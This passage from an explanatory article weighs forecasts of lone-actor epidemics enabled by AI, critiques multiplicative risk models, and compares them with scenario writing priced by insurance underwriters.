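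The experts thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. Their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% on the condition that AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Like the experts' 1.25%, Righetti's 1.0% doesn't account for any new precautions.

| Forecast | Event | Without the AI advance | With it |
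|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone actor, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% a year | 1.0% a year |
| His 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% a year | 0.6% a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts | Any human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028 | 1.5% in 2028 |

The three studies in this table were not independent, although their answers look similar. The reviewers worked from Righetti's draft, he had used the survey's answers for several of his factors, and his superforecasters were chosen because they had done well in that survey. The events also differ, since a "human-caused" epidemic could come from a state's weapon or a laboratory accident. Like the experts Lugar polled in 2004 and 2005, the participants were estimating the chance of something that nobody has seen happen.

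### The case against multiplying

Engineers developed this way of estimating risk, called *probabilistic risk assessment*, for machines. Jackson and colleagues trace it to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which broke a disaster down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and these failures happen without an attacker looking for the reactor's weakest point.

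Righetti cites *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* among the debates over his method. In that 2011 paper, Brown and Cox objected that attackers look for weak points, gathering information and comparing their options before they act. They argued that even experts whose probabilities are well calibrated can therefore mislead a defender, because the attackers may know things that the experts don't.

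Suppose experts correctly judge that a certain method would work for one plotter in five. If plotters can find out in advance whether it would work for them, the other four will use a rifle instead, and nearly every attack that uses the method will succeed. The 20% estimate is correct as an average over all plotters, but multiplying it by the number of attacks that use the method would give about a fifth of the true number of successes.

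Models that leave out adaptation also overstate how well defences work. If attackers use three routes equally often and the government closes one, a model with fixed probabilities predicts a third fewer attacks. But if the attackers switch to the other two routes, the number may not fall. Righetti's doubled radicalisation rate allows for one reaction of this kind, and he suggests that later versions could make the number of people who attempt an attack depend on their chance of success. His operational factor still does not respond to what defenders do.

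Another complaint is false precision. "89,000 people" and "0.15%" look like measurements, but both have very wide ranges, which people tend to leave out when they quote such figures. A framework that Jackson and colleagues describe avoids this by placing risks in broad bands and recording the assumptions behind each one. Bands would suit the evidence here better than percentages do, but a company or regulator needs an estimate it can multiply by a cost or compare with the benefit of a safeguard, and bands don't allow either.

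### What the multiplication is good for

Righetti split the question into factors and had reviewers estimate each one, which revealed disagreements that a single overall estimate could hide. For example, a biologist who thought viruses were hard to make and a terrorism scholar who thought nobody wanted an epidemic could both have said "very unlikely" without noticing that their reasons differed. The reviewers disagreed much less about how many people could carry out an attack than about what would follow. Their median ranges covered about one order of magnitude for the number of people able to attack, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

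The breakdown also shows which research would help. Better evidence on radicalisation could change the estimate tenfold, while a better count of biologists would change it very little. Righetti expects radicalisation to be among the hardest factors to estimate, and thinks government agencies with private information have the best chance of doing so. Laboratory trials can replace some of the guesses about laboratory success, and tests of DNA suppliers can do the same for part of operational success.

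The factors also interact, so looking at one alone can make it seem unimportant, and their combined effect is hard to judge without a calculation. In his simulations, median deaths stay below 10,000 a year if science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their radicalisation rate rises to one per million. If both rise, median deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Defenders of such models can add that a company that releases an AI system has judged the risk acceptable, even if it hasn't written down a probability. The European Union's code of practice already tells developers of the most capable general-purpose models to estimate such risks by "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not say which methods those are.

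These are good reasons to publish the model and argue about its parts, but weaker reasons to base a decision on whether the total is 0.6% or 1.0%, because a single inconsistency about the operational rate can change the total by more than that difference.

### Stories priced by insurers

Righetti studied one kind of attack in depth, and he says his result is probably a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems this capable, since it omits states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax. Carpenter and colleagues worry instead that analysts haven't thought of many of the disasters they should be estimating. They sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. A forecast based on past attacks covers only the first group, and Righetti's epidemic belongs to the second.

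As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of possible disasters while an independent team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the exercise is repeated regularly so that more disasters move from the unimagined group to the imagined one. Keeping the teams independent could help with a problem that affected forecasts after 2001, when scenarios seemed more likely the more detail they contained. A team that had invented a plot would probably find it more convincing than an underwriter would, though the detail could still sway the underwriters, who have to read the story.

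They use a mathematical model to argue that, under reasonable assumptions about costs, this process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than observed events alone. That baseline is easy to improve on for AI-assisted attacks, because an estimate based only on past AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks would be zero. A harder test would be to compare the process with a model like Righetti's, which already uses imagined events.

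The American government's terrorism insurance programme already does something similar to what Carpenter and colleagues propose. In 2024 it asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta on a Tuesday morning, and to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Nobody has ever carried out such an attack, but insurers can give a reasonable estimate because they know which buildings they cover. In the passage that Carpenter and colleagues quote, the programme does not ask how likely the bomb is. Their proposal would require underwriters to estimate that too, and an insurer's policy records don't show how many people want to build such a bomb.
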